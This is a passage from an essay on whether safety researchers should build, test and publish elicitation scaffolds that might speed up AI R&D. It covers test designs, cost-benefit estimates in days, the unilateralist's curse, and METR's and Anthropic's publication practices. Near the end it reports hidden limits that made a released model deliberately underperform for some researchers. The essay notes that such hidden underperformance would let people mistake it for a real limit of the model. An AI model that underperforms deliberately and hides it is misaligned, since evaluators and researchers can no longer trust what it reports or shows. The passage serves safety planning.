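Governments could also try to influence the order. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes giving an international project a monopoly on the most dangerous kinds of training, though its author presents the note as unfinished work. The monopoly would cover only training runs that use more than a set amount of compute and are meant to build AI that can automate AI research, design chips or produce something like an engineered pathogen. Companies outside the project could still train large models for other purposes.

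AI R&D is on the list because Forethought considers it the most worrying ability. Once AI can fully automate its own development, progress could become too fast for people to respond. Governments could enforce the rule by requiring a permit for every large training run, or by making it illegal to produce a large model that is much better at automating AI R&D. The permit system would be more restrictive but less risky than the ban.

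Under the proposal, governments would also pay for "artificial wisdom", meaning AI that helps people forecast, analyse policy, think through ethical questions, reach agreements and learn quickly. They could offer grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy systems that meet a certain standard.

This plan is vulnerable to elicitation. Forethought acknowledges that someone might fine-tune a permitted model until it could do what the rules prohibit. A scaffold could have the same effect without changing the weights. Forethought expects the rules to be enforceable because only a handful of companies can afford such large training runs, and inspectors could watch them closely. But thousands of people can afford to build a scaffold. Regulators would have to test permitted models in the best scaffold available and retest them as scaffolds improved.

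It is also hard to say exactly when a model becomes able to automate AI R&D. Forethought compares the problem to financial fraud, which is illegal even though no law lists every form it can take. A similarly open-ended rule may be good enough for punishing deliberate violations, but it is less helpful to a company that wants to improve its model's general judgement and can't tell in advance whether the result will be legal.

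### The same scaffold on both kinds of task

A direct test could settle much of this dispute for a single technique. The outside researcher could run her scaffold on safety tasks and on AI R&D tasks with the same weaker model, and compare the gains. She would need more than one set of AI R&D tasks, because a scaffold might improve research decisions without speeding up engineering.

| Set of tasks | Example | What a gain would show |
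|---|---|---|
| Safety judgement | Find the hidden flaw in an argument that a model is safe | The scaffold does what she built it for |
| AI R&D judgement | Find the hidden flaw in a plan for a new training method | The gain spreads to research decisions |
| AI R&D engineering | Speed up a program or repair a failed training run | The scaffold is useful for AI R&D in general |

The first two sets should be as alike as possible except in subject. If the safety tasks were short arguments and the others were week-long projects, a difference in the gains might reflect only task length. For a fair measurement of elicitation, she should compare the scaffold with a competent simple loop with the same computing budget. She should also report what share of the model's errors the scaffold removes, since the model may start with a higher score on one set.

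She could address the strongest objections with two more runs. In the first, a skilled engineer would spend two days adapting the scaffold to AI R&D, to show how easily someone could rebuild the technique for that purpose. The second would repeat everything with a frontier model, since a gain that is narrow with a weak model may not stay narrow with a stronger one.

Suppose the scaffold adds 20 points on the safety tasks. The gain would count as confined if the AI R&D results ruled out an improvement of more than, say, 5 points, even after the engineer's changes and on the stronger model. A 5-point gain from a starting success rate of 40% adds only about two days of progress over a year, under the assumptions used earlier for a four-hour task. If the scaffold added about 20 points on the AI R&D tasks too, the gain clearly wouldn't be confined. If it added 8 points, some of the benefit would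 be spreading, and she would have to weigh that against the benefit to safety.

Ruling out a gain of more than 5 points takes a large test. If she ran the scaffold and the simple loop on separate tasks, she would need about 760 tasks for each to get the margin of error down to 5 points. If she ran both on the same tasks, and the scaffold changed the result on only 15% of them, about 230 would be enough. She would need more tasks than this to have a good chance of a clear answer, and the answer would still apply only to the technique, tasks and models she tested.

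No published study appears to have done this. Chen and colleagues come close, but they set their automated researchers to work only on alignment failures. They checked whether the resulting training methods damaged the small models' other abilities, but not whether the scaffold would also help agents do capabilities research. The Conceptual Reasoning Index compares models, not scaffolds, though it could provide some of the safety tasks.

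Researchers could run a first test with little compute by using the code that Chen and colleagues released. They could give the same agents the same small models and the same half hour of training per attempt, but ask them to improve a coding score instead. Running the agents with and without the shared forum and the literature survey would show whether those parts of the scaffold, which seemed to help with sycophancy, help as much with capabilities research. They probably do, because neither is specific to safety.

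## Weighing the estimates and deciding what to pursue and publish

Nobody has shown whether a scaffold's benefits can be limited to safety work, so the outside researcher and the company team have to decide using rough estimates. Safety researchers disagree about how far to trust such estimates. Some prefer a simple rule that safety work should add as little as possible to general capabilities. Others want each project's estimated benefit weighed against its estimated harm.

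### Keeping capability gains to a minimum

Supporters of the simple rule agree that the ultimate goal is to improve safety relative to capabilities, but they doubt that people can achieve it by judging each project on its merits. The estimates are very uncertain, companies compete to build stronger models, and researchers like to believe that exciting work is also good for the world, so most mistakes will favour going ahead. Hospitals discourage doctors from treating their own relatives for a similar reason, even though a particular doctor might do it well.

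"General capabilities" here means abilities that help with almost everything, such as reasoning, planning, doing research and following instructions. Supporters want researchers to measure whether a safety method improves them. Methods that make image classifiers harder to fool usually don't, because they tend to lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. If they became the best way to raise that accuracy, capabilities researchers would rush to work on them, and safety researchers should then work on something else. Some projects mix safety and capabilities work. Making a model's beliefs more accurate improves its capabilities, while getting it to report those beliefs honestly is a safety goal.

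The rule leaves out some indirect effects. Safer products are easier to sell, and even a public warning about AI may attract investors. Supporters consider these effects small and point out that anyone who tried to avoid all of them would have to give up safety work or keep it secret.

The rule is severe for elicitation because a general scaffold directly improves reasoning, planning and research. The outside researcher would have to stop unless she could show that her scaffold hardly helps with AI R&D.

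Researchers may also be biased toward too much caution. Some in the field think their colleagues worry far too much about speeding up AI, because people fear making things worse more than they value making them better, and feel less responsible for harm from doing nothing than for harm from acting. If they are right, a strict rule makes this bias worse. It is hard to say which bias is stronger in general, but someone who has already spent months on a scaffold probably wants to believe it is worth finishing.

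### Comparing the benefit with the harm

A strict rule can also rule out very good projects. Suppose two projects take the same amount of work. The first produces one unit of safety progress and no capabilities progress, and the second produces ten units of safety progress and one of capabilities. The rule favours the first. Critics of the rule would instead score each project as

safety progress − X × acceleration,

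where X is the harm done by one unit of acceleration. The first project scores 1 and the second scores 10 − X, so the second is better unless X is greater than 9.

One commenter on Conjecture's *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* estimated how much harm ordinary safety research does as a side effect. The estimate multiplies three factors:

- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe) as a share of all AI researchers. The commenter puts it at 1% to 10%.
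- B is how much these researchers speed up capabilities by accident, as a share of what they would add if they worked on capabilities directly. The guess is 10%.
- C is the harm from bringing capabilities forward by a month, divided by the benefit of bringing safety research forward by a month. The guess is 10.

Suppose the whole safety field works for one month and produces a month of safety progress. If the same people had worked on capabilities, they would have brought capabilities forward by A months. By accident they bring them forward by A × B months, and each of those months does C times as much harm as a month of safety research does good. The harm, as a share of the benefit, is therefore

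A × B × C.

With A at 1% this is 0.01 × 0.1 × 10, or 1%, and with A at 10% it is 10%.

C is larger than 1 because faster AI progress leaves less time for every kind of preparation, not just safety research. The commenter wasn't sure whether two, ten or a hundred other kinds were of similar importance. On this view, C used to be much lower because there was little useful preparation to interrupt, and it will rise as more of the world adapts to AI. If so, it is probably higher now than when the commenter wrote in 2023.

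The commenter then lowered the estimate to about 1%. Capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of what brings advanced AI closer, and the rest comes from things like more computing power, product experience and a growing pool of skilled people. Avoiding risky topics also harms safety research. The commenter guesses that abandoning 30% of safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting all safety work by 30%, partly because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics and duplicate each other's work.

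Most of the disagreement is about B. According to the commenter, many people in AI safety seem to put it closer to 1, and closer to 10 for the best alignment work. The harm would be 10% to 100% of the benefit if B is 1, and one to ten times the benefit if B is 10.

The dispute over whether RLHF made ChatGPT arrive sooner is partly a dispute about B. Defenders of RLHF research say most of the excitement came from OpenAI's decision to let anyone use ChatGPT for free. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant earlier and used it for research, and it attracted almost no attention. This suggests that how a developer releases a result can matter as much as the result, though it doesn't settle how large B is.

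### Why elicitation is different

The three-factor estimate covers side effects. Another comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* treats deliberate attempts to advance AI for safety's sake as a far bigger issue than side effects, and elicitation is often such an attempt.

When the outside researcher improves a general scaffold, she is doing the same kind of work as capabilities engineers, so the speedup to capabilities isn't an accident. B should therefore start near 1, and be lower if the companies already have something as good or higher if she found an idea they missed.

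Publishing a scaffold also undermines the reasoning behind A. A is low partly because few people work on safety, which limits how much their own work can add to capabilities. But once a scaffold is public, the other 90% to 99% of AI researchers can use it, so its effect depends on how many people adopt it, and the small number who built it hardly matters.

The benefit is also less direct, because a typical safety project produces a finding about safety, while a scaffold contributes nothing to safety until a safety researcher uses it. If no safety researcher would use it, there is no benefit to weigh against the harm. The commenter makes a similar point about safety research in general, that people who call a project harmful on balance often think it doesn't help, and would do better to argue about that.

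The two sides partly agree about deliberate capabilities work. Some who reject the strict rule still think safety researchers shouldn't advance capabilities just to study dangerous behaviour sooner, because the harm is larger when better capabilities are the aim and researchers can usually wait for stronger models. By that reasoning, the outside researcher should study deception with the tools she has and improve them only where her research requires it.

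### A worked example in days

The calculation for a particular scaffold is easier in days than in A, B and C. All the numbers here are illustrative.

In the earlier example, better elicitation raised the output of research labour by 5.9% and the pace of frontier research by 2.3%. Suppose the companies would otherwise have found the same technique four months later. If they all adopt it now, frontier research gains about 2.8 days of progress over those four months. If there is a 50% chance that they all adopt it, the expected gain is 1.4 days.

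Suppose the scaffold also raises the output of safety researchers by 5.9% for four months. Many safety experiments use small models, so safety research may depend more on labour, and this estimate uses a labour elasticity of 0.7 instead of 0.4. The pace of safety research then rises by about 4.1% (1.059^0.7 ≈ 1.041). That adds 5 days of safety research if every safety researcher adopts the scaffold, but only 1 day if a fifth do.

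If a day of each counted equally, the project would be worthwhile in the first case (5 days against 1.4) and harmful in the second (1 against 1.4). The second case seems more realistic, since few research tools spread through a whole field in four months.

But the days probably don't count equally, because an extra day of safety research doesn't give back the day that faster progress takes from everyone else's preparation. If u is the share of safety research that adopts the scaffold, q is the chance that the companies adopt it, and X is the number of days of safety research needed to make up for one day of frontier research, the net benefit in days of safety research is

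5u − 2.8qX.

The table shows the value of X at which benefit and harm are equal.

| Case | Adoption in safety research (u) | Chance that companies adopt it (q) | Safety research gained | Frontier research gained | Break-even X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published and widely used for safety | 100% | 50% | 5 days | 1.4 days | 3.5 |
| Published but little used for safety | 20% | 50% | 1 day | 1.4 days | 0.7 |
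| Shared with selected safety groups | 20% | 10% | 1 day | 0.3 days | 3.5 |

If X is 10, the same as the commenter's value for C, the harm exceeds the benefit in all three cases. Even in the first case, the project gains 5 days of safety research but does harm equivalent to losing 14 days of it.

The commenter's correction changes the answer again. If capabilities research accounts for only 30% of what brings advanced AI closer, then 1.4 days of frontier research bring it closer by only about 0.4 days. That harm is equivalent to about 4 days of safety research, so the first and third cases come out slightly positive, while the second stays clearly negative. The result changed sign without any new information about how well the scaffold works. She would learn more by finding out who will use the scaffold than by refining the 2.3% estimate.

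Several other assumptions affect the result:

- Safety groups might wait longer than companies for an equivalent tool, because they are a small market. If they would otherwise have waited twelve months, the safety benefit triples.
- Some researchers think that alignment progress is serial, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before. Extra labour would then help less than the elasticity of 0.7 implies. The commenter disagrees with this view.
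- A company may respond to better safety research by taking more risk, for example by training a stronger model sooner. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this can offset some or all of the benefit, or even more than all of it.
- Safety research now may be worth much less than later research. The commenter thinks most of it is worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to a catastrophe. A scaffold that will still be useful then is worth more than one that saves a few days this year.

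Christiano's argument that faster progress now slows progress later would reduce the harm, though probably not by much for a coding scaffold.

### Options for the scaffold

The outside researcher can keep different benefits, and avoid different costs, depending on what she does with the scaffold.

| Choice | What it keeps | What it costs or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the project | Her time, for other safety work | Slower research on deception, and no new tool for testers |
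| Use it privately | Faster work on her own questions | Theft or leaks, and results that others can't reproduce |
| Give it to evaluators | More accurate tests of dangerous abilities | More people who could leak it or reuse it |
| Publish scores without the method | Public knowledge of what existing models can do | A hint that the gain is possible, and scores that are hard to check |
| Publish everything | Use and checking by any safety group | Use by frontier companies and attackers, which she can't reverse |

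If she drops the project, she could still study deception by going back to a plain loop and standard prompts. One researcher who was testing how well models can do science was comfortable with ordinary prompting and fine-tuning, but reluctant to keep improving a scaffold or to publish the improvements. The same limit would suit a risk test that needs only a competent setup, but not a test meant to show the most that an attacker could achieve.

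Private use adds little to safety research as a whole. If her group does 1% of that research, the 5 days in the example shrink to about an hour. Private use is worthwhile only if her questions matter more than average, or if the scaffold lets her do something that would otherwise be impossible. But it also accelerates AI research by close to zero, as long as the scaffold stays private. Keeping it private is harder than it sounds. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models from it and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information. A three-person non-profit would probably have weaker defences.

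Sharing the scaffold only with evaluators works well when the main benefit is better testing, because they need only enough detail to run it correctly. The researcher should ask whether they would run it on a company's own systems, where the company's engineers might see it. If her main purpose is to help other safety researchers, sharing it only with evaluators achieves very little.

Readers can learn from published scores that a large gain is possible even if the method is withheld, and a skilled engineer may be able to rebuild the method from a vague description. "A cheap model improved by 20 points with a better scaffold" reveals less than a list of the steps that produced the gain, but naming just the most important step could reveal nearly everything.

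Full publication makes the most sense when the companies' public products already match the scaffold, or when tests show it barely helps with AI R&D. She can also delay publication. Suppose the companies would have found the technique on their own after four months, and safety groups after twelve. If she waits four months, she gives up a third of the safety benefit but avoids almost all of the acceleration.

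The team inside the AI company could let only the safety group use its scaffold, but the restriction would need approval from someone senior enough to deny access to the people training the next model.

### When any one group can decide alone

Several groups may find the same technique, and any of them can publish it without consulting the others. Even if every group means well, the one with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone. This general problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* warns that it leads to more capabilities work in the name of safety than is ideal.

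Suppose ten groups could publish a technique, publication would be harmful, and each group has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would do good. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

If the outside researcher thinks publication is clearly a good idea but suspects that others had the same technique and kept quiet, their silence should lower her confidence. They may have noticed a danger she missed, although they may also have been too busy to write it up.

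Outside review reduces the problem. Suppose each group asks two outsiders and follows the majority of the three opinions. If each person independently has a 10% chance of error, a group makes the wrong choice 2.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the ten groups publishes falls to about 25%. In practice, reviewers who share friends, funders and assumptions will also share mistakes, so she should include someone who usually opposes capabilities work and someone who has built commercial agents, and get their estimates in writing before they talk to one another.

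Giving every reviewer a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic reviewer then decides. A veto is still easier to defend for publication than for private research, since a researcher can publish later but can't take a publication back.

A reviewer can depend on a company for access to confidential material and still disagree with it in public. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating R&D was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with access to unpublished material, and released both its original review and an updated one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. In the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. That is a judgement about the argument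 and doesn't mean that the risk was high.

The outside researcher should decide how to handle her results before she has them. After six months of work she will want to publish, and a large gain will make both the paper and the danger bigger. A one-page policy could include:

1. The tests that she will run before sharing anything, including AI R&D tasks and a stronger model.
2. The results that would lead to each choice. For example, she might publish everything if the tests rule out a gain of more than 5 points on AI R&D tasks, and share the scaffold only with evaluators if they don't.
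3. Who will review the decision, and what happens if they disagree.
4. Who may see the code in the meantime, and where she will store it.
5. A date for reconsidering, because a method worth protecting in January may be common by June.

Such a policy helps only if she can't easily rewrite it, so she should give a copy to her reviewers or her funder at the start. Some safety researchers have proposed attaching to each paper a short sheet on how the work might affect the chance of catastrophe. The sheet would encourage authors to think about harms, but it would come too late to affect whether they do the work.

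### What METR and Anthropic do

METR says its mission is to "discover and publish evidence" about what advanced AI can do, how dangerous it is and which safeguards work. It has published an example evaluation protocol, a standard format for tasks, and guidance on accounting for abilities that testers may have failed to bring out. It publishes measurements much more freely than the details of its tasks, many of which it keeps private, mainly to prevent developers from training on them.

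Critics worry that METR's best-known result, its chart of time horizons, gives companies a target closely related to automating AI research. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a post on LessWrong, compares the chart to Moore's law, an observation about chips that chipmakers came to plan around. The post argues that such measurements shift power from the general public to governments, investors and AI companies. It leaves open whether the overall effect is bad, and accepts that governments seem to learn from the chart.

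A METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, defended the work by arguing that companies already believe AI may soon improve itself and openly aim for this, while most of the public doesn't know it. The public therefore learns more from publication than the companies do. To avoid encouraging a race, METR also published no leaderboard and did not colour the models on its chart by company. Like Christiano's case for sharing information, this defence supports publishing a measurement more strongly than publishing a scaffold.

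METR (2025) also explains that it writes short summaries of its findings, even though they are always somewhat inaccurate, because otherwise people with less context would write them, perhaps with less care. The outside researcher faces the same problem. If she says in the first paragraph of her paper that most of the gain came from fixing the answer format, readers are less likely to conclude that cheap models can now replace researchers.

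According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said in an August 2026 risk report that it doesn't plan to release an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, its strongest line. In the report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and noted signs that its models were getting better at automated R&D. Withholding a model keeps it away from rivals and attackers, but doesn't slow a company that uses it for its own research.

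Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the company's report but hadn't. METR has since reviewed two sections of the company's report, including the one on automated R&D.

In June 2026 Anthropic also limited how far outsiders could use a model it did release, Claude Fable 5, to develop frontier language models. The limits were hidden at first, so a researcher might not have known that the model was performing below its ability. After a backlash, the company said it would make the limits visible, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

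Fortune (2026) reported that Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI told his followers Anthropic had chosen "the opposite of the safe path". He objected that the company still let itself use its best model for frontier research, so the frontier would advance anyway and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that the limits would also hinder AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

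Both criticisms apply to any attempt to restrict a scaffold by purpose. Code that trains a model to find tumours looks much like code that trains a chatbot. If the company team lets only its own colleagues use the scaffold, it may protect the company's lead without slowing the frontier. Hidden restrictions would be especially harmful in safety work, because a researcher could mistake deliberate underperformance for a real limit of the model.

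### Calls to slow the frontier

In 2026 Anthropic also called for leading laboratories to coordinate on slowing or pausing the training of frontier models. According to an account from Fudan University, the purpose was to give alignment research and public institutions time to catch up. Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less, because its rivals would carry on and overtake it. The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, noted the long-standing criticism that Anthropic's policy work is meant to hold back its competitors. In August, Axios reported that the company was not broadly slowing its own development.

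Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, analyses when restraint makes sense for competitors. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if one country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival rushes, the case for rushing too is strong. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so holding back is probably better. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so visible restraint by one can encourage the other to hold back. Carlsmith acknowledges that this fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger.

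Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally does not apply to a small non-profit. A company that stops training loses customers and influence over how others behave. The outside researcher loses very little of either by keeping a scaffold private, and she can still publish her findings about deception. Carlsmith similarly argues that companies that drop out of the race could still provide safety research for everyone.

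A coordinated slowdown would also change how to weigh elicitation work. If the companies stopped training larger models but kept using existing ones, better scaffolds would become one of the main remaining sources of progress. Suppose a scaffold makes current models perform like models three months newer. New models would normally match that within three months, but during a pause the gain would last until training resumed. Publishing the scaffold would then directly undermine the purpose of the pause.

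The same scaffold would be more valuable to safety researchers during a pause, because they would be trying to do as much as possible in limited time. Carlsmith notes that restraint is difficult partly because it also has to allow the alignment research it is supposed to make time for. Sharing the scaffold with trusted safety groups would therefore look better than usual, and publishing it in full would look worse.

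Carlsmith also counts overhang among the possible downsides of restraint. During a pause, evaluators would therefore have good reason to keep measuring what existing models can do with good scaffolds, and to report the results to whoever decides when training can resume.

Even without an agreement, the calls could change X. If they lead governments and companies to prepare seriously, each day before advanced AI arrives becomes more valuable, so acceleration does more harm. If they lead to nothing, X may stay the same. The calls don't reduce the harm to zero, because the 1.4 days in the example are the same whether or not anyone else shows restraint.

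### Signs that a decision was wrong

The outside researcher should write down in advance what she expects to happen, because almost any outcome is easy to explain afterwards. For example, the METR employee who defended the time-horizon chart said that if its main effect had been to speed up self-improving AI, companies would be asking METR how to make their models better agents, business customers would be choosing models by time horizon, and company plans would name a time horizon to reach by a certain quarter. The employee thinks the world looks quite different, but outsiders see few company plans, so the absence of such signs is only moderate evidence against that effect.

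If she publishes the scaffold, several outcomes would count against that decision. A frontier company that had nothing similar might adopt its main idea within weeks. Most of the people adapting her code might use it to train models, or it might work on AI R&D tasks after a few hours of changes when her tests had suggested otherwise. Safety groups might also make little use of it. If she had expected 20% of them to adopt it and only 2% did, the safety benefit in the example would be a tenth of a day, and the 1.4 days of acceleration would remain.

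Suppose she keeps her scaffold private. She was probably too cautious if the companies' public tools match it a month later while other safety groups spend half a year building their own. It would be worse if evaluators without the scaffold declared a model unable to do something dangerous and someone soon showed that the model could do it. She should then ask whether giving those evaluators the scaffold would have changed their verdict.

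The company team can check its decision by tracking which colleagues use the scaffold and for what. If the safety group accounts for 5% of the scaffold's use after three months, the team has mainly built a tool for training the next model. It would also be a bad sign if the safety group had not increased the number of its projects that affect how the company trains, tests or releases its models.
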